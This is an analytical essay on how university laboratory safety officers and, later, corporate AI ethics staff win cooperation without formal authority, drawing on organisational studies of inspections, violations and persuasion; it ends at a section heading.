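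Before the management system, the two ways of dividing the work showed no difference in recorded failures, accidents or problems. This is weak evidence that they were equally safe, because serious accidents were rare and the health physicists left minor lapses unrecorded. The paper gives no accident figures for the years after the reform.

A less charitable reading is that good relations merely shielded the health physicists from scrutiny. Huising herself says that they created a "buffer" between themselves and the managers, who got no opportunity to examine their practices. When managers did examine the biosafety officers, they found a rule with no law behind it and instructions that laboratories could not follow. They might have found similar problems among the health physicists. Complaints led managers to examine the group that scientists liked less, which may not have been the group that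 did worse work.

Two of the seven complaints that stayed in the laboratory support this reading. In one, researchers asked why they did not receive reports of the readings from their film badges, which record the wearer's radiation exposure. In the other, researchers did not know how to report a spill, and other laboratories may not have known either. Huising counts both complaints as resolved but does not say what the health physicists told the researchers, or whether anyone outside those laboratories got the same answers.

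Huising's examples of experts who need such a buffer include researchers who design clinical trials and engineers who decide when a spacecraft launches. She also cites the accounting at Enron and WorldCom as spectacular cases in which professionals failed to control their clients. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was close to the company, and an outsider looking for trouble in 2000 would have learned little from the absence of complaints between them.

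Unlike those auditors, the health physicists had measurements that did not depend on anybody's goodwill. Their wipe samples showed contamination, and their film badges recorded exposure. A manager who suspected that charm was hiding poor work could have asked for these measurements. Huising does not report that any manager did, and she does not use the results herself, although they would have been better evidence of the laboratories' safety than the complaints.

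## Outside inspection, free time and loose supervision as conditions of informal influence

Eastern's coordinators could hardly have done their job under close supervision, though managers who leave safety staff alone can miss poor work. In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey list loose supervision as one of three conditions for relational regulation, along with an outside inspector who is likely to come back and unscheduled time at work. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

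The coordinators at this one university had outside inspection, free time and loose supervision throughout, so nobody saw them try to work without one of these conditions. The case therefore cannot establish that informal influence requires all three. Claims about what would have failed without one are inferred from how each condition helped.

### An inspector who will come back

The consent decree committed the EPA to return and judge whether the new system worked. Huising and Silbey argue that self-regulation fails when it relies entirely on the goodwill of the people it regulates, and that the prospect of this visit made it clear to the coordinators that they would have to answer to somebody. Their notes support this by recording that, before the 1999 inspection, the EHS staff tried and failed to convince the administrators just below the top of the university that it mattered. The environmental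 laws were the same before and after, but the university paid for years of reform only once an inspection had gone badly.

Eastern's earlier history comes closest to testing this condition. For fifty years the specialists had worked under loose supervision and with little attention from the EPA, and nobody noticed that their advice about drains had gone wrong. But the specialists also had professional reasons to keep their knowledge to themselves, so this history does not isolate the condition's effect.

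Informal influence therefore rested on law, even when nobody mentioned it. According to Huising and Silbey, the coordinators' practices would not have existed or been legitimate without the authority of formal rules. They do not apply this to personal goodwill, but it probably holds there too. A coordinator could ask a scientist in a friendly way to bottle a harmless liquid because both knew the EPA would return, and she could present herself as helping the laboratory through an inspection that neither had chosen. Without the prospect of inspection, she would only have been expressing a junior administrator's preference.

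David Gillum was the biological and chemical safety officer at the University of New Hampshire in July 2002, when the federal government published guidance on reporting select agents. Biosafety officers across the country then had to ask researchers to look through their freezers. At New Hampshire, researchers reported anthrax, plague and tularaemia bacteria, as well as ricin and other toxins. Gillum, who described his career in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks the university might never have known about them if nobody had asked. The federal requirement gave researchers a reason to answer a question that an officer could have asked at any time.

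The same law made his job harder in other ways. Many researchers destroyed their materials and stopped the work rather than meet the new requirements. An officer who relies on a law for authority also has to tell people about its unwelcome effects, and Gillum had to tell colleagues in the microbiology department that their nationality now barred them from the programme, which he thought unjust.

### Time that nobody has scheduled

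The coordinators' job description was half a page long and set a schedule for only three duties. They had to meet their department's laboratory safety representatives once a year, inspect its laboratories twice a year, and attend a monthly university-wide meeting. They were also supposed to co-chair the departments' safety committees, but most of those committees met no more than once a semester.

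That left the coordinators a lot of time, which they used to meet one another, search the archives, talk to facilities staff and visit laboratories outside their own departments. Huising and Silbey say that without this free time the coordinators could not have worked out the history of the plumbing. This seems right, since the answer was in blueprints and in the memories of people who had no duty to help. A busier coordinator would probably have passed on whatever the nearest specialist said about drains, even though the specialists disagreed.

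Nobody seems to have planned the coordinators' free time. It came from a job description so vague that they had to work out the job for themselves. A more careful design might have filled their weeks with forms, which would have improved the university's paperwork but left them without the free time that led to the sticker.

The health physicists had more influence in the laboratories than any other specialists in the study, even though their rounds were regular and their days were full of deliveries, waste and wipe samples. Free time mattered to the coordinators because they had to find out what the rules meant. An officer who already knows the rules instead needs enough colleagues to keep up the visits, which may cost more.

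### Managers who keep their distance

Huising and Silbey call the third condition "macromanagement", the opposite of micromanagement. The coordinators decided most of the details of their own work and could ask a hospital, another university or a government official a question without permission. They were careful and deferential with scientists, but they argued with the leaders of the EHS office and criticised them. They could do this because their academic departments supported them. They did not go over those leaders' heads to the senior administration, at least while the researchers were watching.

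A supervisor who insisted on proper channels would have sent the drain question back to the specialists, who had said plumbing was outside their expertise. The sticker also went up despite the specialists' objections, which would have been difficult if the coordinators had worked for them.

However, loose supervision is not good in itself, and it was much of what the EPA had objected to in 1999. A study by Kalev, cited in Huising and Silbey's 2021 review, found that managers more often made decisions that met compliance goals when they had to explain them and knew that the organisation's lawyers would review them. The coordinators had some protection against their own mistakes because they compared answers every week and expected an audit. An officer working alone with the same freedom could settle on a bad standard and keep to it for years.

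### Why the method is fragile

The coordinators never discussed what they were doing as a method. They had come together because each was frustrated, without intending to become a group with a common purpose. Eastern's management system had manuals for inspections and training but none for informal influence, and the senior managers who praised the best coordinators credited their success to personal ability.

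A manager who makes that mistake will try to hire more people of the same kind, and may also see a weekly meeting without an agenda as easy to cut. Huising and Silbey do not report that this happened, but they report that newly hired coordinators did not necessarily join the group. Ordinary staff turnover could therefore have ended the practice even with every post filled and every inspection done on time. Huising and Silbey conclude that organisations cannot count on such collaboration to appear by itself.

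Even at Eastern, a senior administrator had started the weekly meetings, though he meant them for moral support. An organisation can give people a time and place to meet, but it probably cannot decide what they will use the meetings for.

The health physicists did not write down their knowledge either, but their way of working had lasted since 1949, probably because their duties sustained it. Anyone who joined the group had to collect waste and take wipe samples, and so met the researchers whether or not they saw the point of doing so. A new coordinator, however, could do everything in the job description without ever talking to another coordinator.

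### Evidence from other organisations

Eastern's coordinators were part of a much larger compliance workforce. In their 2021 review, *Accountability infrastructures*, Huising and Silbey use the title phrase to mean the offices, roles, programmes and procedures through which an organisation keeps its work in line with outside standards, on anything from privacy to diversity. They quote the legal scholar Laufer's claim that J.P. Morgan has more compliance, risk and control staff than New York has uniformed police officers. They argue that these structures produce compliance only if staff also have spare time and resources to think about what they are doing, and if the organisation accepts that different units will comply in different ways and that some solutions will need revising.

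They doubt that many organisations will allow this. Managers are unlikely to authorise local experiments or the slack time they need, and outsiders prefer a single tidy account. Two of Eastern's conditions therefore conflict, because the inspector who gives safety staff their leverage also gives managers a reason to demand uniformity, which reduces the staff's freedom to find workable answers. Eastern avoided the worst of this because the EPA accepted that some rules would not be followed perfectly, and another regulator might not have.

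The garment industry offers a partial parallel. Huising and Silbey summarise research by Locke and others on international networks of clothing factories, where working conditions improved when managers shared information and solved problems jointly. But many violations began with the buying practices of global retailers, who weren't part of these discussions, and this limited the improvement. After the Tazreen and Rana Plaza disasters in Bangladesh in 2012 and 2013, inspectors working under a new safety accord made factories safer through similar joint problem-solving. They did so without strong support from public regulators, so outside inspectors apparently don't have to come from the state.

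Danish building sites are a less encouraging case. European Union law has required safety coordinators on larger construction projects since 1992. For *Occupational Safety and Health Coordinators*, Ajslev, Møller and Nimb asked 79 industry experts to name the best coordinators. They chose 12 who had at least two nominations, followed each at work and then interviewed them. All 12 saw themselves as building alliances, as Eastern's coordinators might have done. But all 12 also said others saw them as a "necessary evil", and eight said they were left out of decisions about planning and resources, even though the law required their role.

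Ajslev and colleagues argue that these coordinators needed recognition so badly that they struggled to put preventing accidents ahead of social work and showing they were useful. This is an interpretation of interviews, and they did not measure accidents or hours. But it is a real objection to general advice to build relationships, because relationships take time and can become the whole job. The health physicists were less exposed to this problem because they chatted while checking a sink for contamination.

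Huising and Silbey (2018), in *From Nudge to Culture and Back Again*, had already treated working through relationships as only one of four ways to secure compliance, alongside nudges aimed at individuals, bureaucratic rules and roles, and the organisation's culture. On that view, the Danish coordinators lacked help from the other three, though nobody has tested whether more formal power would have turned their attention back to prevention.

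### Biosafety officers today

Many American biosafety officers say they lack formal power. According to Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology, there are only a few thousand of them, and the occupation has no degree of its own and no standard route into it. He traces this to early federal advice, such as a 1979 monograph from the National Institutes of Health that explained how to select an officer but put little emphasis on training one. At smaller institutions, the officer may be a researcher with other duties.

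Officers learn on the job, often from events that no course would cover. In the winter of 2009, a woman in New Hampshire caught anthrax at a drum circle, apparently because the drumming shook spores out of untreated animal hides. Worried owners wanted to get rid of their drums, and the university asked Gillum's team to take them. The hazardous waste building was too small, so within 48 hours the team and the facilities department fenced off part of a parking lot, and people threw their drums over the fence in garbage bags.

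Anyone who worked on that would know how to do it again, but the knowledge spreads poorly. Gillum reports that some officers refuse to share what they know even with others in the profession, because they fear looking incompetent or losing their jobs after bad publicity. The workforce is ageing, so much of this knowledge will leave with retiring officers within fifteen years or so.

*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) describes officers who understand the organisms, rooms and people involved but lack the authority to act decisively. It draws on a national survey, workshops and a two-day meeting of biosafety professionals at Arizona State University in March 2026. Gillum and Vogel agree with the Eastern research that some officers without formal authority shape decisions because researchers find them credible and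 practical. But they say this influence is uneven, and hard to sustain across an institution unless reporting lines, resources and decision rights support it.

People at the meeting also said that raising a concern can damage an officer's relationships, reduce the officer's say in later decisions, or give the officer a reputation for obstruction, so officers sometimes soften a warning, delay it or keep it to themselves. This is a serious problem for relational authority, because an officer whose influence depends on good relations risks some of it with every objection, and the most important objections are likely to annoy people most.

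Gillum and Vogel also point to a drawback of outside inspection. The rules are ambiguous and keep changing, and reviewers may later judge a decision by a stricter standard than the one in force when it was made. Institutions respond by choosing what they can defend under review, which may not suit the hazard. Eastern had at least negotiated the terms of its consent decree, but its laboratories also had to pass inspections by city, state and federal agencies whose demands were not entirely consistent.

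The white paper comes from people with a stake in its conclusions. Gillum is a long-serving biosafety officer, and he and Vogel recommend more authority and funding for biosafety. They do not say how many officers lack authority, or how often research went ahead over an officer's objection. The participants did not necessarily endorse every conclusion. Still, practitioners admitted to holding back warnings, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted to flatter themselves.

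### Can scarce staff afford regular visits?

Gillum and Vogel give a good argument for visiting often. Much of the risk arises between approvals and inspections, when researchers scale up an experiment, new people arrive or somebody replaces equipment. They call this period the least structured part of the biosafety system, and an annual inspection will miss most of what happens in it.

Neither they nor Huising gives figures for staff per laboratory, so the staff time needed has to be a rough guess. Visiting 100 laboratories every two weeks means ten visits each working day. If a visit takes half an hour, including the walk, that is five hours a day, which leaves one specialist little time for licensing, training or analysing samples. With 200 laboratories, about the number Eastern's biosafety officers oversaw, it is ten hours a day. An office of more than fifty people can manage this, but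 a college whose only biosafety officer also teaches cannot.

The health physicists' visits cost less than they seem to, because they were combined with chores that the university would otherwise have paid a contractor to do. The extra cost was the difference between the cost of a specialist's time and a contractor's. That difference grows as specialists become scarcer, because collecting waste takes them away from work such as reviewing pathogen protocols. Universities could give the rounds to a well-trained technician who reports to the specialists, but researchers would soon stop asking questions if the technician couldn't answer them.

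Officers can also save time by visiting fewer laboratories and choosing them well. The health physicists looked in more often on laboratories that seemed tense, but they knew which ones were tense because they already visited all of them. Gillum and Vogel propose reassessing research at key points as it changes, which would take far fewer hours than fortnightly rounds. But somebody still has to tell the officer that the work has changed, and a researcher who sees the officer once a year may not think to call.

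Collecting the information by computer would be even cheaper, but it has worked poorly in university laboratories. *The illusion of accountability*, a paper based on two years of observation, follows the creation of a database for monitoring laboratory hazards. The people building it wanted information but also feared that others would misuse it, and these two pressures together kept the database from serving its basic purpose of surveillance. A researcher who would happily tell a health physicist about a spill may have good reasons to keep it out of a system that managers can search.

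## Why senior scientists can ignore or take over safety rules

Eastern's twice-yearly inspections left written records, unlike the health physicists' quiet corrections. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) used similar records to study which laboratories broke the rules most. They found more violations where the PI had more research money, and safety staff told them that a few eminent scientists ignored inspectors' reports. An officer's tact may have little effect on scientists who never read the officer's emails.

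### Five years of inspection records

The records cover 236 laboratories in nine departments of a research university in the eastern United States, from 2006 to 2010. Department coordinators recorded 5,057 violations, ranging from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste, faulty fume hoods and missing lab coats. All the coordinators used the same protocol and form, and the same team returned to each laboratory, so a change of inspector cannot explain a change in the results. After each inspection, the PI received the findings and instructions to correct any problems.

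Basbug and colleagues do not name the university, but it is probably Eastern. Like Eastern, it had built its own management system to satisfy the EPA and had a coordinator for each department, and Huising and Silbey mentioned in 2013 that a long-term analysis of incidents at Eastern was under way. Silbey co-wrote this study too, so it is not an independent check on the Eastern research, though its inspection records are a different kind of evidence from field notes and cover far more laboratories.

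The researchers measured status by tenure and power by the research money a PI managed each year. They expected tenured and better-funded PIs to have more violations. Psychologists have found that powerful people focus on their main goal and filter out whatever seems peripheral, and a professor with tenure has less need to please the university. The opposite was also possible, since a junior scientist racing to publish might skimp on safety.

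Of the PIs, 182 had tenure and 54 did not. The tenured PIs' laboratories had about 2.3 more violations per yearly record, where the average was 6.6. The difference grew to 2.9 when Basbug and colleagues controlled for the PI's background and publications and the laboratory's size and department. When they also controlled for funding, the estimate fell to slightly below zero, but it was so imprecise that tenure could still have a sizeable effect in either direction. Tenured scientists tend to have more funding, and the data could not separate the effects of the two well.

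Better-funded laboratories tended to have more violations, but the effect was small. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as their averages suggest, a laboratory with twice the funding would have about half a violation more each year. The correlation between funding and violations is 0.20, so funding alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in violations. Among the 55 PIs whose citations the researchers could also control for, the estimated effect of funding was nearly twice as large.

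Another model compared each laboratory with itself in different years, so fixed differences between laboratories or their PIs cannot explain its results. Laboratories had more violations in years when they had more funding, but the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Basbug and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis as confirmed. The pattern was clearer when they sorted funding into bands. Laboratories in the top 5% had about 5.6 more violations than those below the median, and laboratories between the 75th and 90th percentiles had about 3.2 more. Because this model also compares laboratories with themselves, these figures depend on the laboratories that moved between bands, and there may not have been many.

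Grant money could also lead to violations without any arrogance on the PI's part, because it paid for more chemicals, equipment and people. Huising and Silbey observed that scientists with large grants often hired more students and technicians than they had benches for, because universities built laboratories more slowly than research funding grew. The analysis of the records accounted for the number of people in a laboratory, but not for how much space they had or how much hazardous material they used. A conscientious PI with a crowded laboratory might therefore have as many violations as an indifferent PI with plenty of space, but would need more room rather than a firmer talk.

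The researchers also wanted to know whether inspecting laboratories and reporting back to PIs improves compliance. They cannot really tell from their models, because the coordinators inspected every laboratory, which left none for comparison, and no model tracks a particular fault from one inspection to the next. The best evidence that some faults persisted comes from the interviews.

### Deny, dispute, delegate

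The team conducted 105 interviews with coordinators and central EHS staff, some during the inspections and others between 2017 and 2019, after the pattern in the records had emerged. One coordinator described a laboratory that had had the same findings for several years. The coordinator would go through the list with the laboratory's safety representative, return a few weeks later and find nothing done. Eventually the department's safety committee stepped in, and the PI explained, "I kept getting these findings, but I didn't think they were important." Under pressure from the committee, he began to ask questions, and the staff explained the reason for each requirement. The laboratory improved, though it still needed prodding.

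Basbug and colleagues sort such responses into three types. A PI may deny that the rules matter in the laboratory, dispute that a reported fault is a real safety problem, or delegate the repair to somebody junior and take no further interest. One professor sent a coordinator a long and "a little bit vicious" email saying the reported problems were not issues in his laboratory. Another, whom a coordinator called "sort of untouchable", held a prestigious chair and left everything to a laboratory manager who put safety training at the bottom of his list.

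The staff usually began with reminders and explanations, then threatened to involve the department head or the EPA. When a laboratory seemed unable or unwilling to act, they sometimes fixed the problem themselves. Eastern's health physicists gave this kind of help routinely, but here it came after the PI had ignored the staff several times.

One department head never did his yearly online safety training, so the coordinator made an appointment, sat down next to him and guided him through it for two hours. The department head commented throughout on which procedures would and would not work in his laboratory, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested better ways of handling biological waste. The persuasion worked on a very senior scientist, but Basbug and colleagues admit that spending this much time on one person's ordinary training would be impossible if many scientists refused.

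All of these accounts come from the staff, who had good reason to remember the rudest professors best. The researchers did not interview the PIs for this study or watch them respond to reports, and they say they cannot estimate how common each response was. They also describe persistent offenders as a small fraction of the faculty.

### Why laboratories are hard to govern

Rank only partly explains why senior scientists can ignore or take over safety rules, according to Huising and Silbey's *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*. Outsiders also find it hard to understand laboratory work. An officer can see an uncapped bottle but may not know how dangerous it is, and the person who does know is often the one under inspection. Huising and Silbey also describe universities as "loosely coupled", Karl Weick's term for organisations whose parts are only weakly tied together. This lets a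 laboratory adapt to its own circumstances and a department fail without damaging the rest, but it also means that a policy adopted at the top may change little in laboratories. In remarks published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Silbey argues that many organisations outside science also depend on experts whom nobody can watch closely.

Eastern tried to tighten the connection by making only the academic side legally responsible, from the PI up through the department head and the dean. The university's lead lawyer told the design committee that there could be a difference between "who actually does everything and who is responsible", as long as everyone understood it.

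Getting the PIs to notice was harder. The committee tried emails, posters, brochures and meetings. The head of radiation protection reported a colleague's opinion that most faculty were not interested and that nobody could make them interested, and no one in the room answered him. In the end, staff went from office to office registering each laboratory. Each PI had to sign a statement that the details of the laboratory's hazards and staff were correct and that he or she had read a list of responsibilities.

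A signature makes it harder for a PI to plead ignorance after an accident, but it does much less to change what happens beforehand. Huising and Silbey conclude that Eastern did reach high standards, but mainly because helpful staff around the uncooperative scientists kept watch and dealt with problems as they arose. This may be the best a university can do with some professors, but it also allows them to remain uninterested, because other people will take care of safety tasks such as looking after the eyewash station.

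The scientists had a similar complaint about the staff. A PI waiting for the facilities office to repair a fume hood sees the administration as the side that doesn't want to be bothered. Some findings that look like neglect in an inspection record may result from requests that nobody has dealt with.

### A laboratory that picked its own rules

Scientists can also take safety seriously and still decide for themselves which rules to follow. Evans and Silbey (2021), in *Co-Opting Regulation*, studied a 41-member laboratory that worked on blood diseases and cancer at a university medical school. Its PI left daily supervision, including safety, to a senior scientist they call Walter. Evans spent about two and a half days a week there for 17 months, much of the time learning techniques at the bench as any newcomer would, and interviewed 30 of its members.

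They do not name the university or say that it is Eastern, although it had adopted a similar management system after an EPA campaign. Silbey is again a co-author and Huising commented on drafts, so the study comes from the same research circle even if it covers a different site.

Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring practices in 230 recorded events involving hazardous materials, then asked which hazards each practice controlled. The law mainly covers harm to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried about contaminating their experiments and losing the trust of the colleagues they worked beside. Fifteen of the practices controlled all four hazards, and everyone was expected to follow those fifteen every time, whether they came from the law or from the laboratory itself.

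The law required a logbook for radioactive materials so that the university could account for its isotopes, but scientists also used it to find out which of their colleagues they could not trust. A post-doc found a radioactive spill and two unlabelled tubes in an oven he had bought with his own grant. Nobody had signed the log since he last used radioactive material several months earlier. He emailed the whole laboratory and threatened to raise the matter at the next day's meeting. Some people started wearing their radiation badges even when they were not working with radiation. The culprit came forward, and Walter gave a lecture and arranged retraining.

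They were much more relaxed about rules that covered only some of the four dangers. Experienced members wore a lab coat only for work they considered especially hazardous, so others took a coat as a warning to keep away. New students who wore one all the time got sarcastic remarks, and a saying in the laboratory was "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold". A technician's mentor told her that a coat hampered the quick, precise movements the work required and made spills more likely. Walter did stop newcomers who were not wearing coats, because he did not think they knew enough to protect themselves in other ways.

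The scientists followed a few rules only for the inspectors. Fire regulations required 18 inches of clear space below the ceiling, so before inspections Walter walked through the laboratory with a marked stick and removed anything stacked too high. The boxes and equipment gradually returned. He still suggested inspecting every three or six months instead of yearly, because people would then tidy up more often.

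Evans and Silbey call this co-opting regulation. The scientists used the law where it helped them supervise one another and adapted it where they thought they knew better, which kept them in control of their own work. Unlike the professor who never reads an inspection report, they watched one another closely. The PI had delegated safety to somebody with the knowledge and standing to enforce it, rather than to a laboratory manager who puts training at the bottom of the list.

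Their judgement was not necessarily sound. Sheri Sanji was not wearing a lab coat at UCLA when a chemical set fire to her sweater, and a laboratory that puts protecting its experiments ahead of protecting its workers' bodies is poorly prepared for such an accident. Unwritten skills also spread unevenly. One technician forgot a technique that produced very little liquid waste, and threw dishes full of blood and solution into a sharps bin until a post-doc showed him the technique again.

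The explanation is also slightly circular. The researchers counted a hazard as present when members of the laboratory acknowledged it, so part of the finding is that scientists follow rules they believe in. They studied only one laboratory and did not measure injuries. They call its safety practices resilient, but they did not compare it with a laboratory that simply followed the rules.

### Biologists and chemists

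Scientists' beliefs about safety also depend on their field. Silbey compared how Eastern's biology and chemistry departments responded to the same management system. The departments occupied adjoining buildings, used many of the same materials and together produced 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. Responses differed by department, though Silbey had expected them to depend on the size of the hazards or the way a PI ran the group.

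The biologists saw the new rules as an interruption to science. At the meeting where they learned of the plans, the first professor to speak suggested simply refusing, and the others laughed. The chemists regarded safety as part of chemistry, and one told a biologist, "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another." But the chemists had little respect for the safety staff, who they thought knew too little chemistry and lost credibility in front of students.

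The two departments therefore wanted different kinds of officer. The biologists asked for a coordinator who answered to the central administration, because they doubted a department employee could tell a senior professor that his laboratory was dirty. The chemists would accept only someone from inside the department. The university paired each department's coordinator with a partner in the central office and let the departments decide in practice who would lead. Biology's coordinator was handling crises by her second month. Chemistry's first coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy about her lack of authority, and the department went through several people before it settled on one.

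The biologists asked the central office to train their students and supply a list of the most important rules to post above each sink. The chemists refused both. They argued that their hazards varied too much for a single list and that people would ignore any rule not on it. They already had a faculty member and a graduate student inspect each laboratory without warning twice a year. For about six months they rejected the university's inspection form, even though it was adapted from their own. They finally agreed to let the central office join one of the two yearly inspections.

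Silbey traces the difference between chemistry and biology to their histories and to the work itself. Chemists have built laboratories to contain fumes and fire for centuries, and their students go on to companies with strict safety rules. She dates contemporary molecular biology from the invention in the 1970s of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The industry based on it grew up in the 1980s, when hostility to government regulation was strong. A PI in biology can also leave the rules to permanent managers and technicians, while chemistry laboratories rely on changing groups of students and post-docs. Chemists study reactions themselves, so controlling a reaction is part of their research, while biologists often use reactions as tools, sometimes from a ready-made kit.

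Chemistry's system was also a deliberate choice. The department's safety officer, whom Silbey calls Laslett, said that researchers used to ignore orders from the "safety police", such as a ban on shorts. After a 1990 federal rule let laboratories write their own safety plans, he involved faculty and students in writing the rules and inspecting the labs, because he thought people would cooperate with rules they had helped to write. He relied on unannounced inspections as well as goodwill.

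Both departments accepted a system that deferred to their habits, but Silbey gives no figures for violations or accidents, so it is unclear whether both became equally safe. Judging by her account, a safety officer who makes the same friendly visit to two buildings may be welcome in one and seem ignorant in the other. An officer who cannot discuss the chemistry may need to bring a chemist.

### Whom an officer's relationships reach

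The PI decides how many people share a bench, how fast the work must go, and whether anybody takes an afternoon off for training. The students, post-docs and technicians whom Eastern's health physicists knew best have little say in these decisions, and the inspection records suggest that the decisions cause some of the safety problems.

The coordinator who kept going back to the safety representative had a good manner but needed to talk to the PI. Another coordinator thought students in some laboratories would gladly have got involved, but found it difficult without their PIs' support. A student who spends a morning clearing up waste without the PI's backing may only end up behind with an experiment.

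A sympathetic PI also has powers that no officer has. One told Silbey that people always got a chance to improve, but that he would not keep anyone in his laboratory who repeatedly endangered everyone. An officer who persuaded that PI would gain an ally with control over the people working there. The biosafety officers at Eastern therefore had good reason to seek professors' support, but they were wrong to neglect everyone else.

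The laboratory Evans and Silbey studied also gives reason to doubt how much credit the health physicists deserve. Its members enforced the radioactivity rules themselves, with no officer in the room, because a careless colleague frightened them. If Eastern's scientists felt the same, the health physicists had the advantage of overseeing a hazard that laboratories already wanted to control. But the laboratory was just as strict about its most worrying virus, which would have been a biosafety officer's responsibility, so the nature of the hazard cannot easily explain the whole contrast between health physicists and biosafety officers.

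The same fieldwork supports another part of Huising's account. People in the laboratory often cleaned up spills themselves, because calling the safety staff usually meant stopping work and showing everybody they had made a mess. An officer who could help without closing the room, as Eastern's health physicists often did, would probably have heard about more spills.

### Does status matter more than manner?

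The inspection study compared different scientists using the same inspectors and form, while Huising compared two groups of officers in the same laboratories. Each found a difference between the groups it compared. Nobody has recorded both the PI's standing and the officer's way of working in the same set of laboratories, so we can't tell which has the larger effect. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the inspection study counted violations and Huising mainly followed complaints.

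Status is the better explanation for the few extreme cases, in which PIs ignored several people who tried several approaches. Funding and tenure explain little about the other cases. Most laboratories in the records belonged to tenured professors, but Basbug and colleagues say that only a small group persistently ignored reports. Most violations, such as open bottles, therefore don't come from a professor's arrogance.

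How well an approach works also depends on the status of the people involved. The coordinator who sat through the training with the department head succeeded by deferring to his rank. Another coordinator emailed a PI a list of findings under his own name, and the PI was outraged that someone outside the faculty had written to him. The list might have caused less trouble if a professor had signed it, and scientists of lower rank might not have cared who did.

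### When persuasion is not enough

Some PIs responded only to a threat. One coordinator described a professor whose laboratory failed two or three inspections in a row. In its third letter, the university said that it would have to close the laboratory if the problems remained, and that federal law required it to tell any federal agencies funding the work. Basbug and colleagues report that the third letter always got a positive response.

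Yet when they searched the records, they found that the university had closed laboratories only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud, never for safety violations. The threat may work because closure would be so damaging that no PI wants to test whether the university means it, though someone eventually may. Eastern's attorney told Silbey, "We are not going to stop their research", and a professor who heard that would have had less reason to fear the letter.

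Pressure from peers can be more credible. The PI who had ignored the same findings for years began to pay attention when a committee from his own department got involved, and staff told the researchers that they could get an unresponsive professor to act only with the support of other faculty. The chemistry department put a professor on each inspection from the start. Relying on peers works less well when they do not want to be bothered either, as the facilities coordinator at Eastern had half-jokingly pointed out.

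The studies do not test when an officer should turn to sanctions, but the cases suggest a reasonable rule. The officer should first check that the PI knows about the fault, understands the reason for the requirement and is able to fix it. If the fault is still there at the next inspection, further friendly visits are unlikely to help. A fault that could injure someone should not wait until then. At UCLA, according to Basbug and colleagues, the safety staff reported missing lab coats but did not check whether anyone had started wearing them, so they did not know that a sanction might have been useful.

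Sanctions can also come from outside the university. In November 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science reported that the UCLA professor had been nominated as a fellow, an honour that scientists give their peers. Sanji's family wrote to object, and the following month the association decided not to award the fellowship.

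## How AI safety and ethics staff gain influence without authority

A product manager at a technology company decides what a team builds and when it launches, and so has some of the power that a PI has over a laboratory. AI ethics staff need product managers to cooperate but can seldom order them to. Most of what researchers know about how ethics staff win that cooperation comes from interviews at large technology companies. Safety staff at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have a related job, but researchers have studied them far less, and the findings about ethics staff may not apply to them.

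### Whom the researchers interviewed

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the usual company term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while watching them work, and two ran controlled experiments. These studies are therefore better evidence of what staff believe wins cooperation than of what actually does. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

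The best-known early study is *Owning Ethics*, by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019). They interviewed 17 people at established companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Most of the 17 led teams and had strong technical backgrounds. The researchers called them "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, the owner of a project answers for it across departments without doing all the work.

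Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, and four worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI. The researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements, and four participants declined to be recorded.

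Richmond Wong interviewed user experience (UX) professionals at large American technology companies for *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021). UX professionals study how people use a product and design it accordingly. Ethics was not their official job, but some tried to change their companies' values from within.

Such volunteers did much of the early work. According to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), many companies now formally assign people to this work. But a job title does not bring formal authority. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted the power to require changes before a launch, and most did not have it. They had to rely on persuasion, so the researchers called them "ethics entrepreneurs".

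### Getting into a team's work early

Eastern's health physicists had a reason to enter every laboratory at least once a fortnight. Ethics staff rarely have a regular reason to visit a product team, and many teams don't know they exist. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes product managers, usually at larger organisations, who did little about responsible AI because they believed another team was handling it.

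Teams that did consult ethics staff often waited until they had trained the model and were about to launch it. By then, they had to scramble to act on the advice, if they could act on it at all. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they joined while a product was still an idea and their suggestions could shape it. One of them, whom the researchers call Gabriel, thought early contact would remove most of teams' anger about ethics reviews.

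Regular contact is harder to keep up than this suggests. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she had to message engineers to get anything done but could not message them too often, because her role was not supposed to take much of their time. A health physicist who came to collect waste saved the laboratory some work, whereas most of Ayesha's messages asked engineers for something.

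Some staff learned about teams much as the health physicists learned about laboratories. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked a team's manager and an engineer who knew the team which people had the most influence there, and made sure those people were there when he presented his results. The health physicists' rounds also took them to unfriendly laboratories, whereas ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others. This makes sense when time is short, but the teams that never hear from ethics staff may be the ones with the worst problems.

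A formal rule can give ethics staff a reason to visit a team. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. Others did not expect a checklist to change a product by itself, but thought it would alert an expert who could then talk to the team. If they are right, a routine form could help ethics staff in some of the ways the waste round helped health physicists. None of these studies compares teams that ethics staff visited regularly with similar teams they did not, so the evidence that access helps comes from the staff's own experience.

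### Helping with the work

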